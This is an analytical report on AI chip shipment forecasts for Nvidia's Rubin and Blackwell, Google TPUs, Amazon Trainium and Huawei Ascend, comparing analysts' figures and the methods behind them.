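None of the forecasters clearly states whether it counts Rubins as dies or packages, and Nvidia was counting dies for part of this period. The banks appear to have counted packages, judging by the number of packaging wafers needed. JP Morgan's 7.5 million Blackwells and Rubins would need about 620,000 wafers if they were packages, which is between the Morgan Stanley and UBS estimates, but only half as many if they were dies. KeyBanc's count also fits its own wafer estimate only if it is a count of packages.

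However, some details suggest that the banks counted dies rather than packages. JP Morgan expected 1.5 million Vera processors, or one for every 3.8 Rubins, which is close to the ratio in a Vera Rubin rack of one Vera for every four dies (two packages). KeyBanc's original forecast of 2 million Rubins and 12,000 to 14,000 Rubin racks works out at about 154 GPUs per rack, close to the 144 dies in each rack. But both ratios are also possible with packages if many Rubins go into other types of server or have not yet been installed in racks at the end of the year.

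TrendForce's percentages are nearly the same whether GPUs are counted as packages or as compute dies. Blackwell and Rubin packages both contain two compute dies, so only Hopper's relative weight changes. Rubin's share would be 22% of packages or about 23% of dies. DIGITIMES' forecast implies 7.7 million units, and 22% of that is about 1.7 million Rubins. This is close to Nomura's 1.63 million, which suggests that Nomura is also counting packages.

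Nvidia is unlikely to sell 1.63 million Rubin packages in 2026. KeyBanc estimated in April that a Vera Rubin rack would cost about $5 million. At that price, the $20 billion of Vera Rubin revenue for August to October equals 4,000 racks, or 288,000 GPUs. Nvidia would then have to sell another 1.34 million in the last two months or so of the year. Its revenue guidance implies sales of about that many GPUs of all types in those months, so almost every GPU sold would have to be a Rubin.

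The most likely explanation is that the banks are counting production. KeyBanc wrote of a production target, and Nomura's figure is for chip supply. The eight-week lag makes little difference for a mature product, but for a new one it can push a large part of the first year's sales into the next year. Suppose Nvidia begins packaging Rubins in July and increases output steadily until the end of December, for a total of 1.5 million. Only the 720,000 or so that enter packaging by early November would reach customers before the year ends. The other 780,000 would count as 2026 production but 2027 shipments.

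Rack forecasts show the same effect. In April, KeyBanc cut its estimate of Rubin GPUs by a quarter but of Rubin racks by more than half, from 12,000–14,000 to 6,000. Those 6,000 racks would hold only 432,000 of the 1.5 million Rubin GPUs it expected. In March, Jeng and colleagues had similarly expected no significant increase in Rubin production before the fourth quarter and thought rack shipments could come even later. KeyBanc's rack estimate now looks too low, since Nvidia's revenue was already equivalent to 4,000 racks by late October.

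### What delayed Rubin

KeyBanc attributed its April cut to HBM4, the new generation of memory that Rubin uses. Each GPU needs eight stacks, and each stack sits on a base die that controls the memory and connects it to the rest of the package. SK Hynix, which Nvidia had planned to use first, had performance problems with its base die and had to redesign it. As a result, according to the KeyBanc note that LaPedus quotes, server makers moved mass production of Rubin systems from June to September.

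The other two suppliers could not easily replace SK Hynix. KeyBanc heard that Micron's HBM4 yields were below 30%, and Jeng and colleagues wrote that Samsung's yield was "not yet high". KeyBanc nevertheless expected Nvidia to start with Samsung's memory. It thought Nvidia would eventually need all three suppliers, because any two would have too little capacity.

TrendForce named three more causes: new network adapters, much higher power use and a more advanced liquid-cooling system. These affect the rack more than the GPU, so Nvidia can have finished Rubins but be unable to deliver complete systems. In July, KeyBanc reported a further slight delay. Benzinga's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Hardware Rollout May Be Slightly Delayed* (2026) attributed this to slow approval of SK Hynix's HBM4 and problems with the heat lid, the metal cover that carries heat away from the chip.

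News reports give different reasons for Nomura's November cut. EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) listed weak HBM4 yields, limited packaging capacity and the difficulty of cooling denser systems. An AI-generated summary, 金融界's *野村证券下调英伟达Rubin系列2026年供应预测19%* (2026), listed HBM4, heat lids and circuit boards. Both lists include memory and heat. Packaging is the weakest explanation, since TSMC reports high yields and Nomura expects shortages of other parts to leave about a tenth of CoWoS packaging capacity unused in 2027.

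None of the forecasts breaks down the GPU shortfall by cause. The evidence best supports memory as the main cause, because KeyBanc, TrendForce and Nomura all named it and it limits the number of GPUs as well as racks.

Rubin launched on schedule in August. In June, Nvidia's suppliers had expected output to rise from the third quarter, according to Lee (2026) in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*. By November, however, Lee and Li (2026) reported in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* that Vera Rubin faced supply constraints. The delay affected how quickly production grew, so a forecaster could not have detected it from the launch date alone.

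### How much Blackwell made up

Nvidia made up for most of the shortfall in Rubin shipments with Blackwells. A Taiwanese press report summarized by Benzinga in March said that Nvidia was starting fewer wafers for Rubin and had increased Blackwell output, keeping its manufacturing capacity instead of releasing it to others.

TrendForce cut its forecast for 2026 growth in Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments only slightly, from 26.8% to about 26%. The rough calculation in the table sets total 2025 shipments at 100 and applies TrendForce's shares from before and after the revision.

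| | Earlier forecast for 2026 | April forecast for 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 36.8 | 27.7 | −9.1 |
| Blackwell | 77.3 | 89.5 | +12.1 |
| Hopper | 12.7 | 8.8 | −3.9 |
| Total | 126.8 | 126.0 | −0.8 |

TrendForce added enough Blackwells to its forecast to replace about 94% of the Rubins and Hoppers it removed, though the percentage is uncertain because TrendForce rounds its shares. The 26% growth it forecasts also looks low, since Nvidia's statements and revenue suggest growth of about 50% in 2026.

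KeyBanc cut 6,000 to 8,000 Rubin racks from its forecast but kept Nvidia's total for the year at 60,000, which implies that it added the same number of Blackwell racks. The bank thought the total could reach 70,000.

Switching production from Rubin to Blackwell was harder by November. A change made in spring leaves months to produce other GPUs, but by late November it is too late to package a GPU for sale that year. Nomura cut 390,000 Rubins from its forecast, enough to fill about 5,400 racks, but lowered its 2026 total by only 2,000 racks, from 62,000 to 60,000. If all those Rubins had been meant for racks in 2026, Blackwell would have replaced about 63% of them. Nomura moved some of the rest into 2027.

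This substitution explains why forecasts of Nvidia's total shipments held up much better than forecasts of Rubin shipments. The same packaging capacity can produce either type, and Blackwell uses less of it per GPU. But Rubin's planned 8-bit speed is 3.3 times that of the Blackwell B300, so replacing 500,000 Rubins with B300s would leave unit shipments unchanged while cutting the computing power of those units by about 70%.

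### Forecasts for 2027

Forecasts for 2027 show revenue growing much faster than units. Nomura expects the number of AI servers sold worldwide to rise by 54% and revenue from them by 143%, to $886 billion. Revenue per server would therefore rise by 58% (2.43 ÷ 1.54 = 1.58). The bank attributes this to customers moving to more expensive systems and to higher costs for memory, packaging and other parts.

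In August 2026, TrendForce forecast an even larger price increase for Nvidia's racks. It estimated that shipments of NVL72 racks would grow by over 50% and their value by 214%, to more than $710 billion, according to 金融界's *集邦咨询：英伟达(NVDA.US)AI机柜产品世代交替* (2026). If shipments grew by 50%, the average price would rise by 109%.

| Forecast for 2027 | What it covers | Growth in units | Growth in revenue |
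|---|---|---|---|
| Nomura | All AI servers | 54% | 143% |
| Nomura | Nvidia NVL72 racks | 25% | |
| TrendForce | Nvidia NVL72 racks | Over 50% | 214% |
| DIGITIMES | Nvidia high-end accelerators | 18% | |
| DIGITIMES | All high-end accelerators | 65% | |

The 54% and 65% growth rates include chips from companies other than Nvidia. DIGITIMES expects shipments of cloud companies' in-house chips to more than double and Nvidia's market share to fall to 35%. Applying Nomura's 54% growth rate to Nvidia alone would give almost 12 million GPUs in 2027, compared with 9.1 million in the DIGITIMES forecast.

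Nomura forecasts 75,000 racks in 2027, while TrendForce forecasts growth of over 50%. TrendForce's 2026 figure is not public, but if it was also about 60,000 racks, the firm expects at least 90,000 in 2027. Its figures would then imply an average price per rack of $3.8 million in 2026 and $7.9 million in 2027. The 2026 price is reasonable for a year dominated by Blackwell, but the 2027 price is far above the $5 million that KeyBanc forecast in April for a Vera Rubin rack.

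TrendForce assumes that a Vera Rubin system costs about twice as much as a GB300, the main Blackwell system. The switch to Vera Rubin alone can't double the average rack price, because TrendForce expects GB300 demand to continue into the first half of 2027. If Vera Rubins made up a tenth of the racks sold in 2026 and three-quarters of those sold in 2027, the change in mix would raise the average price by 59%. The price of each type of rack would also have to rise by 31% to reach TrendForce's total. The firm expects wafers and memory to become more expensive, but Nvidia's biggest customers had been told to expect a price increase of more than 15%.

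Nvidia's forecast of about 75% revenue growth is much lower than either the Nomura or the TrendForce figure. The comparison is imperfect because server revenue includes parts and assembly that Nvidia doesn't sell. Timing may also explain part of the difference. Nomura's growth rate implies $365 billion of AI server revenue in 2026, less than the about $394 billion that Nvidia alone expects from data centers in roughly the same period. If Nomura counts servers when customers receive them, some of the GPUs in Nvidia's 2026 revenue would appear in Nomura's 2027 total and increase its growth rate.

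Most of Nomura's latest revision was also due to price. The bank raised its forecast of 2027 server revenue by 32% but its forecast of server numbers by only about 5%, so expected revenue per server rose by about 26%. Dividing the new revenue forecast by the old prices would therefore overstate shipments.

Supply-side forecasts for 2027 depend on Rubin's size even more than those for 2026. In July, KeyBanc raised its 2027 forecast for Nvidia to 1.1 million CoWoS wafers, 31% more than the 840,000 it forecast in April and 69% more than the 650,000 expected for 2026. Benzinga mistakenly reported the 69% as the increase in the 2027 forecast. It also called the wafers interposers, although each wafer holds about a dozen interposers.

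At 12 Rubins per wafer and a yield of 95%, 1.1 million wafers would produce 12.5 million GPUs. At nine per wafer, they would produce 9.4 million, close to the DIGITIMES forecast of 9.1 million. DIGITIMES also expects shortages of glass fabric, substrates, circuit boards and memory. Any of these could keep shipments below what packaging allows, so an estimate for 2027 based on packaging capacity is best treated as a maximum.

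TSMC would also have to expand very quickly to meet Nomura's capacity forecast of two million wafers a year, an average of 167,000 a month. If TSMC starts 2027 at 100,000 a month and expands steadily, it would have to reach about 233,000 a month by the end of the year.

Another uncertainty is how much SpaceX will buy. Nomura raised its 2027 rack forecast from 66,000 to 75,000 mainly because of SpaceX, which plans to expand from about 3 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026 to more than 13 gigawatts a year later. But Nomura assumes that SpaceX will add only about 7 gigawatts. In Nvidia's March 2025 example, a gigawatt of data center capacity held about 6,000 racks, so the 9,000 extra racks would need about 1.5 gigawatts. A delay to about a fifth of the 7 gigawatts would therefore cancel the increase in Nomura's forecast.

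Rubin Ultra is unlikely to change shipments much in 2027. KeyBanc expects it to contribute only late in the year, and TrendForce expects its share to be low because Nvidia hasn't settled the memory and server design. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reported that problems with a large circuit board had delayed the Kyber rack and that customers had rejected a temporary alternative. Nvidia may still be able to sell Rubin Ultra in its current type of rack. DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia is considering versions with less memory, which would let the same HBM supply support more GPUs.

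### The slowdown expected in 2028

Nomura expects the number of AI servers sold to grow by only 3% in 2028. According to 金融界, Nomura and Goldman Sachs both warned of a possible "air pocket", or sudden slowdown. Nomura's reasons include limits on data center construction and financing, and technical problems with Feynman, the generation of Nvidia GPUs after Rubin. Feynman will require more complex packaging, more powerful cooling and optical connections between chips.

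The bank tracks plans for 79.7 gigawatts of AI data centers, but only about 37 gigawatts are confirmed or on schedule. The rest could be delayed by a lack of money, power or permits, or by slow construction. If many of these projects are late, customers will have nowhere to install more servers, even if TSMC can produce the chips.

Nomura's forecast that server shipments will grow by 3% in 2028 is hard to reconcile with its forecast that usable CoWoS output will grow by 29%. For both to be correct, each server would need about 25% more packaging. This could happen if GPUs were larger, so that fewer fit on a wafer, or if servers contained more of them. Otherwise some packaging capacity would go unused or some chips would remain unsold. An analyst who relied on packaging alone could therefore forecast almost 30% growth in shipments, compared with Nomura's 3%.

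## Google and Amazon chips, whose makers rarely publish shipment numbers

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips but mostly use them in their own data centers or rent them out through their clouds. Neither reports chip revenue that an analyst could divide by a price to estimate shipments, as is possible for Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates Google's shipments from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies most TPUs. Its first estimate for Amazon relied on evidence from two large data center sites and was too high by a factor of 1.8.

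### Counting TPUs from Broadcom's revenue

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom turns this into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a calculation with four steps:

1. Take Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, which includes networking chips.
2. Keep the 65% to 70% that Broadcom attributes to custom accelerators.
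3. Subtract sales to customers other than Google.
4. Divide the rest by the average price of a TPU.

In fiscal 2024, Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion, including $8 billion to $8.5 billion from custom accelerators. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

Revenue of $20 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on November 2, implies about $13 billion for custom accelerators. Epoch AI assigns about $12 billion of this to Google, based partly on estimates that Google provided 90% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue. Google's capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025, and the same increase in TPU spending would give a similar figure of $12 billion or $13 billion.

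No public source gives the price Google pays, so Epoch AI adds up the costs of the compute dies, memory, packaging and other parts, then applies Broadcom's gross margin:

Price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
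| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

Epoch AI considers a margin from 50% to 65% plausible. For a v7 that costs $5,050 to make, this range gives prices from $10,100 to $14,400. The same spending would buy 30% fewer chips at the higher price.

Outside estimates are close to Epoch AI's prices for the older chips but not for the v7. One semiconductor research firm put the v7 at $8,000, another analyst estimated $13,000, and The Information reported $12,000.

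### How the product mix changes the count

The mix of TPU models matters even more than the margin. The $12 billion Google spent in 2025 would have bought 2.9 million chips if they were all v6es, but only 1 million if they were all v7s. The table uses invented mixes to show the cases in between.

| v6e share of units | v5p share | v7 share | Average price | TPUs for $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
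| 100% | 0% | 0% | $4,100 | 2.9 million |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | $4,670 | 2.6 million |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | $5,460 | 2.2 million |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | $6,250 | 1.9 million |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | $12,000 | 1.0 million |

These are shares of units. In the fourth row, v7s make up a fifth of the chips but 38% of the spending. Mistaking the unit shares for revenue shares would give about 2.3 million TPUs instead of 1.9 million.

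Google says little about the mix of TPU versions, so Epoch AI relies on launch dates and conversations with experts. It assumes that TPU production switches quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Chips designed for inference (running finished models), such as the v6e, are made alongside training chips such as the v5p and v7. In 2025, the v6e was the main inference chip. The v5p stayed in production, and v7 production began in the second half of the year.

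In January 2026, after hearing from experts, Epoch AI assumed faster switches between TPU generations and slightly lower margins for Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, this raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%. The chip count probably changed little because newer chips cost more, while lower margins make every chip cheaper. The estimate of computing power can therefore be far off even when the chip count barely changes.

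The method can also be used to check other estimates. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) cites estimates from the Chinese brokerage GF Securities of 2.76 million TPUs shipped in 2024 and 2.85 million in 2025. Dividing Google's estimated spending by the 2024 count gives about $2,600 per chip, less than Epoch AI's price for the cheapest model in production that year. If Google bought equal numbers of v5e and v5p chips, the spending would cover about 1.7 million, much closer to Omdia's count of 1.5 million. GF's 2025 count implies an average of $4,200 per chip, which would be possible only if very few were v5ps or v7s. Either GF's counts are too high for both years or Google pays less than Epoch AI thinks.

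### The third quarter of 2026

Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that roughly 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second. At $12,000 each, they would cost $9.6 billion. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reported that Broadcom expected AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion for its August to October quarter. If custom accelerators still made up 65% to 70% of that revenue, they would bring in about $14 billion to $15 billion. At the same price per TPU, Google's 2025 share of 90% would imply about 1.1 million TPUs, and the 78% share that HSBC forecast for 2026 would imply about 950,000. These figures exceed 800,000 partly because Broadcom's quarter ended a month later, while sales were growing.

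Google's share is harder to estimate in 2026 because Broadcom has more large customers. It began shipping OpenAI's first custom chip in the quarter to August 2, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and sales of Meta's chips were rising too. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic, but with TPUs, so an analyst who subtracted Anthropic's purchases along with those of OpenAI and Meta would undercount TPUs.

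A Broadcom-based count also misses TPUs that Google develops with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) forecast about 400,000 of these in 2026 and nearly 5 million in 2028. (A TPU is a type of ASIC, a chip designed for a particular use.) Google buys the memory for these chips itself to avoid Broadcom's 15% to 20% markup on memory, so MediaTek's revenue per TPU should be lower. Adding MediaTek's revenue to Broadcom's and dividing by the price of a complete TPU would therefore still give too few chips.

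### TPU forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Analysts have repeatedly raised their TPU forecasts. Jon Peddie Research's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reports that production forecasts for 2026 rose from about 2 million to about 4 million. Morgan Stanley had expected 3 million TPUs in 2027 and 3.2 million in 2028 (GuruFocus, *Alphabet Poised for Revenue Boost as TPU Production Outlook Rises*), but in December 2025 it raised these figures to 5 million and 7 million (Fortune, 2025).

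Parameter, a financial news site, reported that GF raised its 2027 forecast from 6 million to 7.9 million, and PWS reported that JP Morgan raised its forecast for the same year from 5 million to between 6 and 7 million. The highest forecast for 2028, apart from one outlier, is from Fubon Research, a Taiwanese firm, and was reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*.

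| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, before December 2025 | | 3 million | 3.2 million |
| Morgan Stanley, December 2025 | | 5 million | 7 million |
| GF Securities, March 2026 | 4.5 million | 7.9 million | |
| GF Securities, August 2026 | 4.5 million | 8.8 million | |
| JP Morgan, revised | | 6–7 million | |
| Fubon | | | 12–15 million |
| Unnamed analysts | 4.3 million | 10 million | Over 35 million |

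The last row is the outlier. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* attributed these figures to Google, but Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* credited analysts with the same 2026 and 2028 figures. Analysts are the more likely source, since Google doesn't disclose TPU volumes. Counterpoint expects MediaTek's nearly 5 million chips to be 26% of all custom AI server chips in 2028, which implies a total of about 19 million. The forecast of 35 million for TPUs alone is almost twice that.

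Forecasts of TPU shipments for 2026 look high compared with Epoch AI's counts. Epoch's third-quarter figures imply that about 485,000 TPUs shipped in the second quarter. Even if Broadcom had shipped as many in the first quarter, and shipments rose 65% in the fourth quarter as they did in the third, the year's total would be 3.1 million. Adding MediaTek's 400,000 would make it 3.5 million, a million below GF's forecast.

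The disputed v7 price could explain the gap. If Epoch AI still uses about $12,000 and the true price is $8,000, its count should be 4.6 million, not 3.1 million. But most published estimates support the higher price. GF may instead count chips earlier in production, which would move some of 2027's shipments into an earlier year.

Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecast that custom-chip shipments would triple between 2024 and 2027 while Google's share fell from 64% to 52%. TPU shipments would therefore grow about 2.4-fold (3 × 52 ÷ 64). That implies 6.7 million TPUs in 2027 using GF's count for 2024, or 3.7 million using Omdia's.

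Fubon's forecast would put Google's shipments level with Nvidia's, which Fubon expects to reach 12.4 million GPUs in 2028. The firm says each of Google's ninth-generation TPUs will have four compute dies, so Google would need more than twice as much manufacturing capacity as in 2027. Fubon doubts that TSMC could provide enough and expects Google to need Intel as well. Similarly, Counterpoint says one planned MediaTek TPU depends on an Intel packaging process that will not enter mass production until late 2027.

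In November 2026, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of the TPU 8i by about 1 million chips, or roughly 20%, according to 界面's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026). Broadcom designs the 8i, which is mainly for inference. Google planned to order more of the 8t, a training chip developed with MediaTek, but had not decided how many. Kuo said Google made the change because it was prioritizing the development of new models while parts and electricity were scarce. Total TPU shipments may therefore fall by much less than 1 million, although a forecast based only on Broadcom would show the full cut.

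Some published descriptions mistakenly swap the two partners. The Next Web assigned the 8t to Broadcom and the 8i to MediaTek, but Broadcom said it had begun shipping the 8i.

### How much depends on outside customers

GF and JP Morgan both raised their 2027 forecasts mainly because they expected companies other than Google to use more TPUs. Alphabet, Google's parent, began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026. It expected to record the vast majority of revenue from its existing sales agreements in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*.

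Anthropic is the largest known outside customer for Google's TPUs. Of the more than 1 million TPUs it committed to in 2025, it would buy about 400,000 and rent 600,000 through Google's cloud, according to SemiAnalysis. The rented chips should be included in a forecast of all TPU shipments but not in a forecast of outside sales. Adding Anthropic's full commitment to a total that already covers Google's cloud would count the rented chips twice.

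Anthropic later agreed to take another 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to Rallies' *Broadcom to Supply 3.5GW Google TPU Compute for Anthropic Starting 2027*. The first million TPUs needed slightly more than 1 gigawatt, so 3.5 gigawatts could power up to 3.5 million similar chips, or 40% of GF's forecast for 2027. The number is probably lower if newer TPUs use more power, and the deliveries may extend beyond 2027. The deliveries also depend on financing, and Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund data centers for Anthropic and OpenAI.

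Some analysts forecast Google's outside TPU sales in dollars. The investment bank Evercore ISI expects $75 billion in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026). Morgan Stanley estimated that every 500,000 TPUs sold to outside data centers would add about $13 billion to Alphabet's revenue, or about $26,000 per chip. At that price, Evercore's figures would mean 2.9 million TPUs in 2027 and 4.3 million in 2028. Dividing by the $12,000 per chip that Google pays Broadcom would more than double these counts, but it would ignore Google's margin and any other equipment included in the sale price.

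### Amazon's Trainium2 and the data center estimate

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It had no supplier's accounts comparable to Broadcom's, so it used evidence from Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Satellite data and Amazon's statements suggested that two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1 million Trainium2s running at the end of 2025.

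Large sites are hard to hide, but they contain only part of a company's chips. To estimate the total, an analyst has to divide the number of chips at the sites by their share of all the chips deployed:

Total Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ (sites' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

Epoch AI later published a version of this model with the following inputs.

| Input | Central estimate | 90% range |
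|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle, Indiana | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Chips at Madison, Mississippi | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| Sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | | 70–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | | 60–90% |
| Total Trainium2s | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million |

If both shares were at the middle of their ranges, the sites would hold 58% of all Trainium2s, and the total would be about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's simulation gives a slightly higher central estimate. Epoch AI first published a figure of 2.5 million, which was near the top of the model's range.

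The evidence for the shares was indirect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly at older sites, was 15% of its year-end capacity. It also reported that Anthropic's needs were much larger than Amazon's. Amazon said that Trainium2 revenue grew by 150% in the third quarter of 2025, as Rainier came online, so 60% of that quarter's revenue was new. This suggested that Rainier held most of the chips, but it did not show exactly how many were elsewhere.

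In February 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the total at "over 1.4 million" Trainium2 chips, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million in March. Because a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's computing speed, this lowered the estimate by more than 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The model was most clearly wrong about how many chips Amazon had outside the two sites. Its estimate of 2.5 million implies that the sites held 41% of all Trainium2s. If the sites had 1.03 million chips, their true share of the 1.4 million total was 74%, close to the 77% that the model's upper limits allow. An overcount at the sites can't explain the whole error, because 41% of 1.4 million is only about 580,000 chips, fewer than the lower ends of the two sites' ranges combined.

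The site count could still be part of the problem. By October 2025, Amazon had confirmed only "nearly" 500,000 chips at New Carlisle and had not confirmed that Madison used Trainium2s. In its report on Amazon's results, Converge Digest still described Rainier as a 500,000-chip cluster.

The 1.4 million figure is just inside the published range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. With Epoch AI's usual twofold gap between the bounds, a 90% range centered on the first estimate of 2.5 million would have run from about 1.8 million to 3.5 million and missed it. Widening that range enough to include 1.4 million would have raised the upper bound to about 4.5 million. When a total depends on a guessed share, the range should allow for the guess being badly wrong, as well as for measurement error at the sites.

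An older estimate based on supply was much closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times as high as in 2024, so the two years together would total about 1.4 million.

### Trainium shipments by year

Amazon's disclosure is a cumulative total. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' production estimates to divide it into about 300,000 Trainium2s in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second half.

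Growth in Amazon's total shipments is much less certain, because estimates of 2024 shipments of its older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, range from 200,000 to 1 million. If Amazon received few of these in 2025, its total shipments that year were 1.1 million, which is either more than double the 2024 total (if that was 500,000) or about 15% below it (if it was 1.3 million). Each older chip has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so total computing power grew by at least 80% in both cases.

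In February 2026, Amazon also said that Trainium and Graviton, its line of general-purpose processors, together brought in revenue at an annual rate of over $10 billion. Converting this figure into Trainium shipments would require knowing Graviton's share. Amazon also earns revenue from a chip for as long as customers rent it, so the figure depends on earlier deliveries as well as new ones.

CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS' $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy* reports that Amazon had just started shipping Trainium3 and expected customers to commit to nearly all of its supply by mid-2026, with Trainium4 to follow in 2027. The article gives no number for either chip. Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3s in 2025, but some of those would not have reached Amazon until 2026. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its February 2026 estimate, so its total for Amazon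 was probably slightly too low.

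## Huawei's Ascend chips and the disagreement over how many are made

Huawei ships more AI chips than any other Chinese company but doesn't publish how many. Estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to more than 800,000. Both sides in the US dispute over export controls have used these estimates to argue about which chips Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China.

### The rival figures for 2025

The US Commerce Department gave the lowest figure. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls there, told Congress that Huawei's production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. That month, TrendForce contrasted this estimate with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver over 800,000.

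Gulf News published Bloomberg's figures in *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The most detailed estimate is in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. After the year ended, the market-research firm IDC estimated that Huawei had shipped about 812,000 chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

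| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | | | 200,000 or fewer | |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 | | Up to 1 million |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |
| IDC, after the fact | | | 812,000 | |

A 910B has one compute die and a 910C has two, so the die totals for Bernstein, an investment research firm, and for Patel and colleagues follow from their chip counts. The two estimates differ by 15% in chips but by 39% in dies.

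Counting each 910C as two chips doesn't explain the gap with the Commerce Department's estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated that 2.9 million dies would make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which is correct only if each two-die 910C counts as one chip. Bloomberg listed dies and chips separately, and its figures leave 400,000 dies that weren't used in 910Cs. If those went into 910Bs, Huawei would have made 700,000 chips, the same as Bernstein's total. Kessler didn't define "chip" in his testimony, but halving Patel and colleagues' 910C count would still leave about 480,000 units.

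Revenue also suggests a figure well above 200,000. Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Sales of 200,000 chips would imply an average price of $37,500, but a 910C board cost only about 90,000 yuan ($13,400) at the start of 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. At that price, Bernstein's 350,000 910Cs would have brought in $4.7 billion, leaving a plausible $8,000 for each 910B. The higher estimate's 653,000 910Cs would have brought in about $8.8 billion, more than Huawei's total. But Huawei may have charged less in 2025, and it kept some chips for its own cloud, so revenue isn't enough to choose between 700,000 and 805,000.

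### What the low figure may leave out

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Most Ascends probably didn't qualify. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained through an intermediary, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's best estimates for 2024 and 2025 total 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which contain 1.9 million dies. Even if Huawei lost a fifth of its dies in packaging, the TSMC dies could have supplied every Ascend in both years.

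Kessler's wording fits this explanation, because he referred to production capacity, and shipments can also draw on stockpiles. TechInsights also found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910C.

However, a count of wholly Chinese chips should have been far below 200,000, since CXMT, China's main memory maker, had shipped little HBM. The department may instead have counted all chips with Chinese-made dies, wherever their memory came from. But 200,000 would then be too low by the estimate of Patel and colleagues, who expected SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs.

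Another possibility is that the estimate covered only part of Huawei's sales. Bloomberg reported that Huawei had told customers it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, with about 100,000 more reserved for its own cloud division and possibly for state-linked projects. Huawei also improved its output over the summer, after Kessler's testimony.

### From dies and memory to finished chips

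Each 910C needs two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM, so whichever runs out first sets the limit:

Finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

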